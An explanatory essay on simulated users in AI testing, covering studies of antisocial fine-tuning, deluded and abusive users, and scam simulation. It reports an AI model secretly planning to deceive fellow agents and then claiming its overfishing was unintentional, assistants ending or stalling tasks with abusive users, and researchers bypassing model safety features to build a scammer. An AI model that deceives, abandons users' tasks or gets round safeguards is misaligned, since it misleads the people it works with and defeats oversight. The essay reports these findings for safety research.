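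In January 2022, after two meetings with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Tesla decided to recall the 53,822 cars with this software and disable the option. Tesla knew of no crashes caused by the option. Insurance Journal (2022) quoted the company's chief executive, Elon Musk, as writing that "there were no safety issues".

Tesla's engineers designed the option, so the software wasn't copying human drivers by accident. The case is still useful because it concerns a violation that people commonly commit and that often does no harm. Musk's position is somewhat persuasive, since a car moving at 5.6 mph can stop in less than a meter once it starts to brake moderately hard, and the conditions were stricter than those most people apply.

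The weakness is that the conditions depended on what the car detected, so a car that failed to detect a cyclist would keep rolling. A full stop gives the sensors more time to correct such a mistake and the cyclist more time to react. A company's decision to allow rolling stops also has wider effects than one driver's decision to roll through a stop sign, because the software repeats it in every car whose driver has turned the feature on.

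The regulator still had concerns after the option was removed. Fortune (2023) reported a recall of 362,758 Teslas whose software could, among other faults, fail to bring them to a complete stop. In October 2025, the regulator opened an investigation into traffic violations by Teslas driving themselves, including running red lights. The investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles (NHTSA, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). We can't tell from either case whether the software learned these violations from people.

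The simulated drivers around such a car should still roll through stop signs, because the car will meet real drivers who do.

### Does training on bad conduct change the model?

A developer may want to use one model both to predict people's behavior and to interact with them. That could be a mistake if learning about bad conduct changes how the model treats people.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) tested a version of this in *Social Priors*. They started from 1,625 everyday uses of AI, such as reviewing scientific literature, and had a language model write matching sets of documents about them, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. Each set had four versions, each attributing a different motive to most users: helping others, exploiting others, pursuing legitimate goals of their own, or just finishing the task. In the antisocial version of a policy brief on literature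 reviews, for example, researchers use AI to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders.

They trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model, on about 12,000 documents of each version. The copies then played a trust game, in which the model has $10 and chooses how much to send to another player. The amount triples on the way, and the other player may send some of it back. Before choosing, the model saw a record of the other player's ten previous exchanges:

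| Other player and record | Sent by the prosocial model | Sent by the antisocial model |
|---|---|---|
| Person, generous | $8.6 | $7.3 |
| User of an AI assistant, generous | $8.6 | $3.7 |
| Person, exploitative | $4.3 | $0.1 |
| Random device, exploitative | $5.4 | $7.2 |

The antisocial model's distrust was specific to people, particularly those who use AI. Sending almost nothing to someone who has cheated ten times is sensible, and the prosocial model arguably sent too much. The second row is more worrying because the antisocial model limited what it sent to someone with a good record.

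It also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, while none of the other models did so for more than 2%. This suspicion didn't make it safer, since it was more willing than the original model to help with malicious requests.

In another test, five simulated fishers shared a lake that held 100 tons of fish. Whatever they left each month doubled, up to 100 tons, so they could catch 10 tons each indefinitely. Groups made up of the original model kept the lake going for all 12 months. When the researchers replaced one fisher with the antisocial model, none of 15 groups lasted the year, and they lasted 3.7 months on average. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 lasted. In every run, the antisocial model's private notes for its first month contained a plan to mislead the others. In one run, it planned to catch 2 tons more than the limit it had just agreed to, and then told the group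 that this was unintentional.

Some of the damage may have come from the training itself rather than its antisocial content. Groups of five prosocial models lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, whereas the original model always did. Kumar and colleagues also report that the training hurt performance on some benchmarks and caused formatting failures, which they only partly repaired.

### From descriptions to real misconduct

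When antisocial documents made up 1% of the training text, the model endorsed their account of AI users 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after training on ordinary web text alone. This may alarm builders, because a set of real customer conversations could easily contain 1% misconduct.

But the two percentages measure different things. The antisocial documents present exploitation as the main reason people use AI, so a model is trained on many claims that most people are bad even when these documents make up 1% of its data. In a conversation dataset with 1% misconduct, the other 99% is evidence that most people behave acceptably. If a model learns what is typical from such data, it should learn that misconduct is rare.

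Unpleasant content alone didn't produce the effect either. Kumar and colleagues trained other copies on emotional accounts of good and bad luck that was nobody's fault, and these copies didn't become nearly as suspicious of users. Training on text about misbehaving AI produced a different pattern. The documents' claims about people seem to have mattered more than the tone of the writing.

There is still a reason to worry about simulators. The researchers cite earlier experiments in which fine-tuning a model on insecure computer code made it behave badly in unrelated situations. That is closer to training a simulator on real misconduct, because the model practices the bad behavior instead of reading about other people doing it. A model that has learned to write a fraudster's messages could carry some of that behavior into its role as the assistant. None of these experiments tested a user simulator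 trained on real conversations, so they don't show how large the effect would be.

### Keeping the user and the assistant apart

The obvious precaution is to use separate models for the simulated user and the assistant. Anything the user model learns from hostile conversations then stays out of the assistant, unless the assistant trains on the user model's messages.

The assistant often has to train on conversations that contain such messages, though, because it needs to learn how to answer them. A developer can have it learn only from the assistant's side. Let $x_t$ be the pieces of text in a conversation, and let $m_t$ be 1 for text the assistant wrote and 0 for text the user wrote. The training loss is

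$$-\sum_t m_t \ln \pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The model still reads an insult as part of the conversation so far, $x_{<t}$, but training teaches it only what to write next and never rewards it for predicting the insult.

This lets a developer keep customers who swear, lie and send half a sentence, as long as the agent's replies are ones the model should repeat. Leaving out the user's words does not correct bad replies. If the recorded agent gave in to every customer who shouted, the model will learn to do the same.

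*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) gives an example of pairing difficult users with good replies. Developers often train assistants to be warmer, but this can make them more willing to answer harmful requests. Cheung and Yang suspected that the training conversations partly caused this, because in most of them the assistant is warm and also does what the user wants.

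They took a set of real chatbot conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in three ways:

- In the ordinary warm version, it made only the assistant's replies warmer.
- In the user-only version, it made the user blunt and skeptical and left the replies alone.
- In the paired version, it made the user blunt and the replies both warm and calming.

They then fine-tuned four small models on each version. The ordinary warm version made two of the four more likely than before to answer harmful requests. The user-only version restored much of the lost safety but added little or no warmth to most of the models. The paired version made all four safer and warmer than they were originally.

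The evidence is weaker than that sounds. The researchers made eight comparisons between the paired and ordinary warm versions, using four models and two safety tests. Only three of the differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When they repeated the experiment with mental health conversations, five of eight were. They also chose bluntness after trying ten personality types on one of the four models, using one of the same safety tests, and that model showed some of the largest gains.

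The scoring may also have made the models look safer than they are. Both tests counted an answer as harmful if it contained none of a list of typical refusal phrases, such as "I'm sorry", and a model that has learned to calm people down may apologize more. Nearly all of the tests also used a single message, so they don't show whether the models would give in to someone who kept pushing.

This experiment shows that training on difficult users doesn't have to make an assistant worse, and that the replies paired with their messages matter. It can't show that abusive messages are safe to train on, because a blunt, skeptical user is hardly misbehaving. A natural next step would be to test actual abuse with the same calm replies.

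### Testing with deluded and distressed users

Separating the two models also lets builders test assistants on conversations that would be dangerous to hold with real people. Builders face the same choice about whether to include delusion and distress, though neither is misbehavior.

For *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 personas based on 40 publicly reported cases in which a chatbot had reinforced someone's delusions. A language model played each persona in conversations with six chatbots. The persona started with small talk and became more distressed until they mentioned self-harm or harming others. Each conversation had two versions with the same distress, but in one the persona also held a delusion, such as believing they had a spiritual mission.

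In the conversations with a delusion, fewer than 5% of replies from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed it to any degree. Llama-3.3-70B endorsed it in 41% of replies, and three smaller open models did so in 53% to 61%. The smaller models also offered less help. When the persona talked about harm, OLMo-3-7B directed them to professional or social support in 37.2% of its replies in conversations without a delusion, but in only 8.3% in conversations with one.

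The models could recognize the distress. When asked to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate almost every time, whether or not the persona was also deluded. This step made harmful replies less common when the persona was only distressed, but made almost no difference when the persona was also deluded. A developer who had left delusions out of the simulation would have concluded that the fix worked.

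Two clinically trained raters checked whether the simulated users expressed what they were supposed to. Their agreement with the intended labels was high for distress and moderate for delusion. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that the messages are more stylized than real ones and that real distress follows a less neat course.

In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated patients less predictable. They used 516 published therapy cases to build maps of how a person's problems affect one another. For example, anxiety may lead someone to avoid talking about personal troubles, which isolates them and makes them more anxious. Some links start out hidden and can emerge during the conversation. The patient model was trained to favor conversations from which another model could reconstruct the map.

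Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed SimAI's patients and those of three earlier simulators. They gave SimAI the highest average rating for authenticity (4.60 out of 5), but rated its patients less consistent than those of the best earlier simulator (3.87 compared with 4.47). Li and colleagues suggest that a patient whose behavior varies more may seem less consistent.

The team then used 42 simulated patients to test three assistants in long conversations. GPT-4o was the riskiest, followed by Gemini 3 Pro and then Claude Opus 4.5. These are older models, and Li and colleagues say the results depend on how valid the simulated patients are. The professionals' ratings support the validity of individual conversations but can't show how common such patients are among an assistant's users.

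### How often are real users hostile?

Tests with abusive users usually contain far more abuse than an assistant normally meets. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight assistants harmless tasks while a scripted user moved from frustration to insults to sustained abuse. By the fifth message, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended 24 of its 48 conversations outright, while four assistants, including Claude Fable 5, had ended none. Claude Fable 5 offered to continue in all 48 conversations but did visible work on the task in only 7 of its final replies, compared with 44 for Grok 4.5.

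This helps a company choose an assistant, but the company also needs to know how often it would matter. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined 777,453 English conversations from 2023, most of them from a website where people compare chatbots. They searched about 1.5 million user messages for phrases on a list of hostile language and also used labels from an OpenAI moderation tool. The list, the tool or both flagged 4.96% of the messages.

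Many of those flags had nothing to do with hostility toward the assistant. For instance, the moderation tool flagged requests for racist jokes, and the phrase list flagged swearing in fiction. After checking samples, the researchers estimated that 0.90% of messages mistreated the assistant. Much of this mistreatment involved trying to override its rules or pressure it for sexual content, rather than anger.

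The conversations averaged about 1.9 user messages each. Even if each message containing mistreatment came from a different conversation, only about 1.7% of conversations would contain any. In the earlier booking assistant example, A was the better choice as long as fewer than 3.2% of customers were hostile, so at this rate the company should buy A. In a test where every customer is abusive, B would look better.

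However, the 0.90% figure may be too low. The researchers also read 29 messages that neither method had flagged and found four that one of the methods should have caught. A sample of 29 is too small to correct the figure reliably, but if the share is similar across the whole dataset, the methods missed more mistreatment than they found.

The rate also depends heavily on who uses the assistant. The share of conversations with a harassment flag ranged from 0.54% for one model to 7.21% for another. Most of this difference was already present in users' opening messages, so it came mainly from differences between the models' users. People who visited a website to compare chatbots in 2023 may have little in common with a bank's customers today.

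A simulator needs to produce hostility at the right moments as well as at the right overall rate. Zeng and colleagues found that attempts to override the model's rules were concentrated in the first message, while insults and threats built up over a conversation. Hostility was also more likely right after the assistant had apologized, perhaps because assistants apologize when something has gone wrong. A simulator that made 0.90% of messages hostile at random would miss these patterns. A fixed script like the one Guey and colleagues used also misses them, because its user becomes abusive even when the assistant has solved the problem.

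### Harm to people

Keeping the models apart protects the assistant, but it doesn't protect the people who build, test or supply data for a realistic simulation.

Simulating users avoids one serious harm because no real user is involved, but people who read the conversations can still find talk of suicide distressing, even when a program wrote both sides. Aquilina and colleagues had five people rate conversations, some of which included talk of suicide and self-harm. Two were members of the research team, and the others were computer science students who agreed to take part after a written briefing. A builder can limit readers' exposure by using automated judges for most of the reading, as this team did, and asking people to check only a sample.

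Realistic personas also need realistic sources, and the most useful ones are often private. A simulated customer fine-tuned on support chats may repeat details a real customer typed. Aquilina and colleagues used only public cases and mixed features from several of them so that no persona matches an individual. Li and colleagues relied on published case reports and are waiting for the publisher's permission before releasing the profiles. Both approaches still leave privacy risks, because a patient who agreed to a case report may not have expected to become the model for a simulated patient, and an unusual combination of details can sometimes identify a person without a name. Mixing cases reduces the risk of identification but makes the personas less faithful to any real person. Personas based on demographic labels contain less private information but can produce stereotypes.

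A convincing simulation of harmful behavior may also work on real people. *Promoting Online Safety by Simulating Unsafe Conversations with LLMs* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a game, still in development, to teach people about scams. One language model plays the scammer and another the target, while the player advises the target. The researchers ask players whether they have been scammed before and use cartoon icons to make clear that the conversation is a game. They also leave out some features of real scams, such as phone calls and long delays. A less faithful simulation is justified here because players can learn the warning signs without going through the whole experience.

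The researchers also found that they could bypass many of the models' safety features, which they say concerns them. The same scammer could talk to a real person instead of a simulated target. Using a separate model for the scammer doesn't prevent this, since the scammer is the dangerous part. A builder can keep the model and its instructions private, connect it only to simulated targets, and publish the results without the program. But then other researchers can't check whether the simulated scammer behaves like a real one.
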